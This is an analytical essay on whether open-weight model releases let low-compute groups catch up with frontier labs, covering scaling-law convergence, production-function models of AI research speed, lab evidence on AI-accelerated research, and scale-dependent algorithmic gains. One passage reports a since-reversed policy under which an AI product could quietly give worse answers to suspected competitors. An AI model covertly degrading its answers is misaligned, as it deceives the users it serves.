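Two developers each start by spending $1,000. Every year, hardware gives them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The low-budget developer keeps spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The 3.57 figure comes from dividing the annual growth in compute for the largest training runs of 2010 to 2022, which was about fivefold, by the annual gain in hardware.

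| Year | Leader's spending | Low-budget model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader is by then spending about 70 times as much and later spends hundreds of thousands of times as much. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

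A second version of the model is closer to the situation of someone who downloads weights. In this version, a user has a fixed budget for running models, and the size of model that budget can run is assumed to grow ninefold a year, based on the slowest price decline found in one analysis. A model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute to train, so the user catches up quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this in the market. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best at any price. Their evidence on cheap training was inconclusive, though the gap seemed to be constant or growing when measured by parameter counts, a rough stand-in for training compute.

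The model assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in method. If the leader instead keeps all of its improvements secret and the low-budget developer gains only from better hardware, the formula gives a gap of 0.49 after ten years, more than five times the figure in the table. So the argument relies on the kind of publishing that Lambert describes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, accepts that secrecy could slow the catch-up substantially, but points out that secrecy doesn't prevent it in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely.

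The argument could also fail for models trained on something other than human text. The original paper explains convergence by saying that models get closer to a fixed target, the way people write. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data let a model learn things that aren't in that text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their results hold for models trained in these ways. This is a serious gap, because labs now use both heavily. They are also unsure whether the results hold in competitive settings, where a tiny advantage may be enough to win.

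Another problem, raised in the follow-up, is that the answer depends on how one measures ability. Fogelson and colleagues prove that scores on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, must eventually converge. On a measure without a limit, scores generally converge only if they grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster than that. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, which is fairly close. But the longest task the first can finish half the time is about 69 steps, compared with about 693 for the second.

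Either kind of measure could be the right one for AI research. If a small group needs a model that can reliably code and run a certain kind of experiment, a cheap model will eventually be able to do that, and any further lead at the frontier won't matter. But the leaders will stay ahead if the value lies in handing over longer and longer projects. Even if cheap models do catch up, the gap may widen first.

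### The worry about lost control

Gundlach and colleagues also describe a "governance window", the period in which large organizations have a clear lead and rules can target them. Releasing a strong model's weights can shorten that period. In July 2026, when Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but not yet published its weights, Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy and safety assume a small number of companies run the strongest models. Those companies can screen requests and check customers' identities, and a government can tell them to do so. Publishing the weights of a model as strong as Kimi K3 would put the model beyond such controls.

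There is also little time to prepare. Clark cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was somewhat longer on tests that require a complete, multi-step attack. Clark also sees early signs that open models can do AI research, since Moonshot had Kimi K3 write a GPU compiler that matched or beat the standard tools on the tests it supported. But he notes that Moonshot didn't report using the compiler to train its models, and he suspects that the company had tuned Kimi K3 to do well on benchmarks.

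Clark expects the spread to bring some benefits, including a boom in new businesses and more independence for "anyone who can run the model". The need to be able to run the model limits the risks as well as the benefits. A recipient with enough chips of its own can use Kimi K3 without anybody knowing, but a small group usually has to rent it from a host. The host can check customers and keep records much as the developer could. For the largest models, control therefore weakens first over recipients with a lot of hardware. Hosts are still a weaker check than a single developer, because customers can switch between them.

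Those who welcome the spread reply that control by a few suppliers is dangerous. Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which its product could have quietly given worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. A small lab that depends on a closed model for its research has reason to care, since its supplier may also be its competitor. The Microsoft letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, although it accepts that modified copies of released weights are hard to trace.

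Smaller models make supervision through hosts harder. The larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Commey. An academic with four such GPUs, or anyone else who bought them, could run several copies. Such a model is much less capable at research than Kimi K3, so how far Clark's worry applies to groups with few chips depends largely on how quickly models of that size improve.

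## Can more AI researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The speedup that a group with few chips gets from a downloaded model depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question.

### A formula for research speed

Economists use the constant-elasticity production function to predict how much a factory or a country will produce from its workers and its machines. Tom Davidson, in the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, applies it to AI research:

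Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour, whether from people or AI. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The disputed parameter, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 when ρ is negative and above 1 when ρ is positive. We choose units in which K, L and Y all equal 1 today, so Y = 5 means five times today's pace.

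Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so the labour term shrinks towards zero. That leaves [α × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to α^(1/ρ) × K. With equal weights (α = 0.5), this gives a ceiling of 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's pace, which is about 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), which has no ceiling.

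The table shows how much faster research goes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, again with equal weights.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

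The ceilings differ enormously, but the values in the column for ten times the labour range only from 1.8 to 3.2. Most of the debate about ρ concerns runaway improvement, where labour grows by a factor of 100,000 or more. The disagreement matters much less for a small group that goes from ten researchers to the equivalent of a hundred.

The formula for the ceiling contains K but not L, so a group with a hundredth of the compute has a hundredth of the ceiling, for any negative value of ρ. A group that already has many people per chip is also closer to its own ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, a group with ten times as much labour per unit of compute as the baseline could speed up by at most 2.3 times, compared with 5.7 times for the baseline.

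### Is the ceiling low?

The low estimates of the ceiling are based on data from other industries. Davidson is responding to an Epoch AI post that used a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. As far as Davidson has heard, other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

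Davidson doubts that such estimates are very informative about AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, but here they are applied to changes of several orders of magnitude. They also account for the number of workers but not for how good or fast those workers are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. The sample is small, and the result applies to a release only if the model is better at research than the people who download it. A model that is only as good as an average researcher would add to the number of workers in a good university group but not improve their quality.

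Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well until it finds new ways of working. Fast AI researchers might find those ways in days or weeks. Davidson adds an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AI workers replace compute completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that the ceiling can't be a law of nature, but it doesn't help anybody who downloads a model, because the AI workers would need far more compute to do the arithmetic by thinking than a chip needs to do it directly.

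Davidson's objection about the compute that experiments need matters more for small groups. Research depends on experiments, and better methods reduce the compute each one needs. If a lab learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, it can run twice as many trials on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these still need as much compute as before because labs use every efficiency gain to train better models. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller trials, though this depends on how well small trials predict large ones. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet AI progress has not slowed.

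*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fit that second answer. The compute used for training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of largest-scale runs that the world's chips could support falls by roughly a sixth to a third each year. Still, the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were growing quickly over the same period, which could have hidden a bottleneck.

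Davidson's remaining objections rest largely on judgement. He asks how fast AI would improve if trillions of the best possible researchers started work today with today's chips. They could run smaller trials, stop bad ones early, design better ones and optimise every step of training. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He also argues that the formula treats research as limited by its weakest link, whereas labs could improve AI in several ways and need only one that works with little compute. Some of the alternatives he lists, such as generating better training data, also use a lot of compute, though building better software around an existing model uses less. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept that the ceiling is low.

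His own estimate is that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. A download brings a more modest increase in labour. If that increase is a hundredfold, his range implies a gain of between 6 and 10 times, provided the group doesn't have to give up experiments to run the model.

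### What the labs' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI labs instead of factories. They collected 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute that will do the job. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that can easily replace staff with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee, while a lab that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 10% more compute per employee.

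The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead to about 28% more compute per employee. At that value compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research progress as more researchers are added.

Whitfill and Wu then measured the compute input as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, instead of experiment compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. That number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. In theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier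 experiments.

The two versions give such different answers from the same data because they use different prices. In both, wages took up a shrinking share of the labs' spending. One version uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the labs appear to have been replacing people with compute as it got cheaper. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose even faster than wages because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. By that measure, the labs spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

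Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and methods.

| Version | Elasticity with experiment compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

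They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity in the first column below 1, which makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would limit progress to roughly 300 times today's pace, a ceiling too high to matter to most recipients.

The second column looks more stable than the data justify. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. One news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fit, which helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly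 wrong".

If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the elasticity would not change, since it depends only on changes over time. But the ratio is doubtful, because Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that everything else, including experiments, used about nine times as much compute as the final runs. The news report may have counted more of that compute as training. Wu worked on both studies, and both of the original researchers are among the nine who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

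In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at how much labs spend on compute, rather than how that spending changes over time. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows how much output responds to that input. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending, or about two-thirds. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1, the exponent is then two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, so doubling labour alone raises the total research input by only 26%.

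Ho and Whitfill measure the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. If returns are above 1, acceleration can be self-sustaining. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1 when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, returns fall by a factor of about three and all the central estimates drop below 1, so acceleration isn't self-sustaining even without a hard ceiling. The returns are uncertain in either case because the figures for inputs leave out academics and other outsiders whose ideas the labs use. They think experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve, would be more informative than further statistics.

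Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the trial, such as using AI workers instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Two models from autumn 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) offers a test that doesn't require a value for ρ. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would have to be true now for AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of a more capable model on research effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

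They set the return to research at about 1, since research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. From past models, they estimate that the effect of efficiency on this index is about 6.5. The remaining quantity must then be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

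To estimate how far off the threshold is, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of that month. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, and even if it is right, it implies a productivity gain of only about 9% per point. The effect seems to be growing, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

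The 9% figure also gives a rough upper estimate of how much a release raises a recipient's productivity. A group whose best available model improves by five points would become about 50% more productive if it had as much compute per researcher as Anthropic, but most recipients have less.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models research as many tasks that complement each other. "Capability" is the share of tasks AI can perform, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. In this model, both have to improve. If AI is very efficient but can do only some of the tasks, progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. A fixed stock of chips also gets too little work done if AI can do every task but needs a lot of compute to do so.

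The first of these limits has a simple formula. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

where L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of tasks AI can do, and s is the elasticity between tasks, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times what the people could do alone. At 90% it is more than 360 times. The people a group already has therefore matter a great deal while AI can do only part of the work, and hardly at all once it can do nearly everything.

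When Tadepalli ran the model many times with uncertain inputs, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80% of them. But the model includes only inference compute, not the compute used for experiments, so the 49% figure doesn't show whether AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments.

### Evidence from inside the labs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The factor could be from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmarks used, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain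 the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of this to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic thinks rivals lack know-how as well as chips.

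Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to rule out. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He assumes that progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research and development compute to the power 0.45, a formula he takes from Ryan Greenblatt. Counting the added compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. As a rough calculation, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

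If he is right, Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to what a group with little compute would gain, because Anthropic could add chips as its AI researchers improved, while a small group that downloads a model's weights can't.

In an earlier note for METR (July 2026), Thomas Kwa guesses that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would only double the overall speed of research and development, because the work also needs compute. This agrees with Greenblatt's formula, since 3.5 to the power 0.55 is almost exactly 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and both his number and Greenblatt's are judgements, not measurements.

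The same formula casts doubt on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. A gain that large would make research 2.1 times as fast overall, but Anthropic described the overall gain as "well short of" 2. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says AI is very unlikely to help as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

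Google DeepMind's account was at first less dramatic. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some of the work. By then AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes written mostly by AI had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

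That could mean that experiments were the limit, so faster coding made little difference. But the lab may also have gained little usable labour, because about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The October finding shows that a lab can automate most of its coding without a large overall speed-up, but it doesn't show which input was holding the lab back.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself. His account and the October assessment can both be true, because the later models came after that assessment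 and a "major factor" need not be a large acceleration. There are also other reasons for faster releases. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and several launches close together don't necessarily mean that research has sped up.

### One release, two recipients

An example with invented numbers shows how these estimates apply to open weights. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of experiment compute and labour, which is the production function with ρ = 0 and equal weights on the two inputs. A small group with 1 unit of compute and 10 researchers has an output of √10, or about 3.2. A rival with 100 units of compute and 100 researchers has an output of 100, about 32 times as much.

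Now both groups download a model that does the work of 1,000 workers per unit of compute, and each spends half its compute running it. The small group has 0.5 units left for experiments and 510 workers, 500 of them AI, for an output of about 16. The rival has 50 units left for experiments and 50,100 workers, for an output of about 1,583. Research becomes about 5 times faster in the small group and about 16 times faster at the rival, so the rival's output rises from about 32 times the small group's to about 99 times.

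The small group gains less because it started with more people per chip. If it had begun with one researcher instead of ten, both groups would have gained a factor of 16 and the lead would have stayed at a factor of 100.

The result changes if the rival already had an equally good model. Before the release, the rival would have been producing 1,583 to the small group's 3.2, or about 500 times as much. The release leaves the rival's output unchanged but raises the small group's, so the rival then produces 99 times as much.

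If experiments were harder to replace (ρ = −0.4), running the model on half its chips would leave the small group slightly worse off than before, because the extra workers wouldn't make up for the lost experiments. Running it on a tenth of the chips works better. The small group then has 0.9 units of compute for experiments and 110 workers, and its research output rises to about 1.5 times what it was. The rival has 90 units and 10,100 workers, and its output rises to about 3.6 times what it was.

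| | Small group's output | Rival's output | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, neither has the model | 3.2 | 100 | 32 |
| ρ = 0, only the rival has it | 3.2 | 1,583 | 500 |
| ρ = 0, both have it | 16 | 1,583 | 99 |
| ρ = −0.4, neither has the model | 2.4 | 100 | 41 |
| ρ = −0.4, only the rival has it | 2.4 | 358 | 146 |
| ρ = −0.4, both have it | 3.6 | 358 | 99 |

Substitutability mostly determines how much a release is worth. Lowering ρ from 0 to −0.4 cuts the small group's gain from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.5, which could easily determine whether it finishes a project that needs a fixed amount of progress. Who gains most depends on compute and on prior access to a comparable model. At both values of ρ, the rival gains more than the small group if neither had such a model, and gains nothing if it already had one. To work out which recipients a release favours, it is therefore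 more useful to find out what models they already use than to estimate ρ more precisely.

The example assumes that the model can do everything a researcher does, which no released model can yet. Suppose instead that it can do half the tasks, and that its labour combines with the staff's as in Tadepalli's model. With ρ = 0 and half the compute running the model, the small group gains a factor of about 1.6 and the rival a factor of about 1.7. The rival's lead grows only from 32 to 33, because each group's staff limits what it can get from the AI, and the small group has a tenth of the rival's staff but only a hundredth of its compute. If the rival already had the model, the release cuts its lead from 54 to 33. So the worry that a shared model widens the gap applies mainly to models that can replace most of a research team.

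The example also ignores that fifty thousand AI researchers will often have the same ideas or wait for the same results. Economists allow for this waste by raising research effort to a power below 1. With an illustrative power of 0.5, the rival's lead at ρ = 0 grows from about 6 to 10 if neither had a model, instead of from 32 to 99. If the rival already had one, its lead falls from about 22 to 10. The rival still gains more if neither had a model and gains nothing if it already had one, but a small group with a good idea has a much smaller lead to overcome.

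## Do improvements found in small experiments hold at large scale?

A group with few chips can run only small experiments, so what it can discover with a downloaded model depends on how well small trials predict large ones. Suppose the model proposes 500 changes to a training method, and the group tests each one for two hours on a single H100. If a change that helps a small model helps a large one just as much, the group can find the best of the 500 in about 1,000 H100-hours. But if the best changes do nothing until the run is thousands of times larger, the group will discard them along with the failures. More AI researchers would then only produce more ideas that the group can't tell apart.

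Researchers measure improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. For a scale-dependent improvement, the gain rises with the size of the run, so a small experiment can understate it. Small experiments can also make a method look better than it will be at large scale. In a 2026 essay on software progress, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many methods that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

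### Sorting past innovations

Josephson's claim that the most valuable improvements take a lot of compute to find comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a study by XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. The team followed successive models within families such as GPT, Llama and DeepSeek, where they hoped the training data would change least. If a method appeared only in the largest models, they took that as a sign that it needed a lot of compute. They based most of their estimates of the gains on the papers that introduced the methods.

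| Innovation | What it does | Estimated gain | XLab's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once | 20 to 50 | Needs large compute |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few of many sub-networks for each token | 7 to 11 | Needs large compute |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the earlier ones | 4.8 to 7 | Needs large compute |
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | About 1 in training, but generates text up to 12 times faster | Needs large compute |
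| Rotary position embeddings | Encode how far apart words are | 1.7 | Works at any size |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.67 | Works at any size |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less movement of data on the chip | 1, but runs 2 to 4 times faster | Works at any size |

Josephson estimates that the first group accounts for "perhaps ~99%" of all historical gains. Because gains multiply, the share depends on how one adds them up. On a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count twice as much as one, the table's figures give 86% to 89%.

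The team then tested five of the seven methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured each method's gain by comparing how many steps models with and without it needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
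| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The values in the first two rows rise with model size, as the theory predicts, but they never exceed 1, and the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller. The changes that supposedly work at any size lost much of their benefit. Some of the numbers also conflict. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the unchanged model's 3.542, which is a gain above 1 by the study's own definition. The experiments also left out the Transformer and mixture of experts, which account for most of the estimated gains, so the main conclusion depends on an interpretation of older papers.

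Those papers don't clearly support it either. The smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train, according to Sanderson and colleagues. On the chip assumptions used earlier, that is less than four H100-hours, or about $10 at today's prices. It matched or beat translation systems that had used more than 20 times as much compute. So the most valuable innovation on the list already showed a large advantage in a run that almost anyone could now afford. Sanderson and colleagues accept that such ideas often start at small scale. Their classes describe the scale at which a method helps most, not the scale at which someone could first notice it.

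The more useful question for recipients is therefore how large a test has to be. Josephson suspects that leading labs learn enough from "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, without constantly running experiments at frontier scale. A well-funded start-up could rent that many chips for a while, but an academic with four GPUs could not.

### Steeper lines

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT group behind the "meek models" argument, provides the best experimental evidence on scale dependence. An earlier estimate held that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for those gains by removing innovations one at a time from a small Transformer. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together with the Transformer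 itself, they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the design it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Other innovations in the literature added less than a factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The proposed explanation is that Transformers gain more from each increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending both trends to 2023 compute levels and including estimates for other changes gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a second scale-dependent change for a factor of 3.7, and everything else combined for a factor of only about 2.6.

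That second change began with an error in small experiments. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rules gave too little to text, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original tests. Following the rules wasted little compute on small models but more on larger ones. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion.

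Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's steeper scaling line on models of no more than 29 million parameters. Epoch AI puts their largest runs at about 10^18 operations, roughly an hour on one H100. A small group can also train a new method at several small sizes and see how its advantage changes. The weak point is the extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude. When Epoch AI simply extended the lines, it got a gain of over 20,000-fold instead of 3,360-fold.

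An invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) helps show how large a gain a small group would see. In the example, mixture of experts has a gain of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 operations and 4 in runs of 10^25. The table gives the gains at the scales in between, assuming the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute.

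| Operations in the run | Approximate H100-hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 1,100 | 1.4 |
| 10^22 | 11,000 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 110,000 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.1 million | 3.1 |
| 10^25 | 11 million | 4.0 |

Someone who tests only at the smallest size could easily dismiss the method. Testing the old and new methods at the first three sizes would show the upward trend, and would take about 24,000 H100-hours, or roughly $35,000 to $75,000. A university group could manage that for one or two favourite ideas, but it is a lot of money for a group with hundreds to test. A method that hurts small models but helps large ones would be harder to discover, because the group would have to keep paying for tests of something that looked like a failure.

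Davidson uses the example to argue that scale dependence would hardly slow a leading lab whose compute stopped growing. Suppose the lab trains with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the lab records a gain of about 3.3. If it had tested its new methods at the first year's size, the gain might have been 2.5, not much lower. This is reassuring for a lab already at the frontier, but it is little evidence about a group whose runs are thousands of times smaller. That group is near the top of the table, and the lab is near the bottom.

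A recipient that adds chips also gets more from the scale-dependent methods it already uses, even if it discovers nothing new. This is probably why Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such methods as moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless compute is limited too.

### Muon as a counterexample

The Muon optimizer was first used on NanoGPT, a task that researchers now also use to test AI agents, and was later used to train trillion-parameter models. Gundlach and colleagues compared two older optimizers, SGD and Adam, and found that Adam's advantage stayed about the same as models grew. If most optimizers behave like that, small trials are a fairly good guide to how they perform at large scale, which may explain Muon's success.

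Muon wasn't ready for large models as first published, though, and Moonshot had to adapt it. Moonshot's Moonlight test used over 50,000 times as much compute as a two-hour NanoGPT trial. Muon's inventors didn't have to pay for that test because they had published the idea and a company with more chips wanted it. A small group that used a downloaded model to find a similar method could expect such help only if it also published, which would give everyone else the method.

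Muon is famous because it worked, so it doesn't show how often improvements found in small experiments hold at large scale. Measuring that would require counting the NanoGPT improvements that larger labs tried and dropped, but labs seldom publish their failures.

### Better data

Epoch AI's other explanation for fast software progress is better training data. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold improvement, and it is hard to believe that changes in model design alone produced that much. Epoch AI credits the case for data to the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text. Better data also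 explains more easily than scale dependence why capabilities kept rising over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Some of this progress reflects how compute is counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The recipient of an open model benefits from this kind of training because someone else has already trained the larger model.

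In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public datasets and model designs with up to 10^19 operations (about 11 H100-hours) and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so a team could work on data without redesigning the model. Together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below Epoch AI's tenfold guess, perhaps because the experiments left out post-training, private methods and any gains that appear only at scale.

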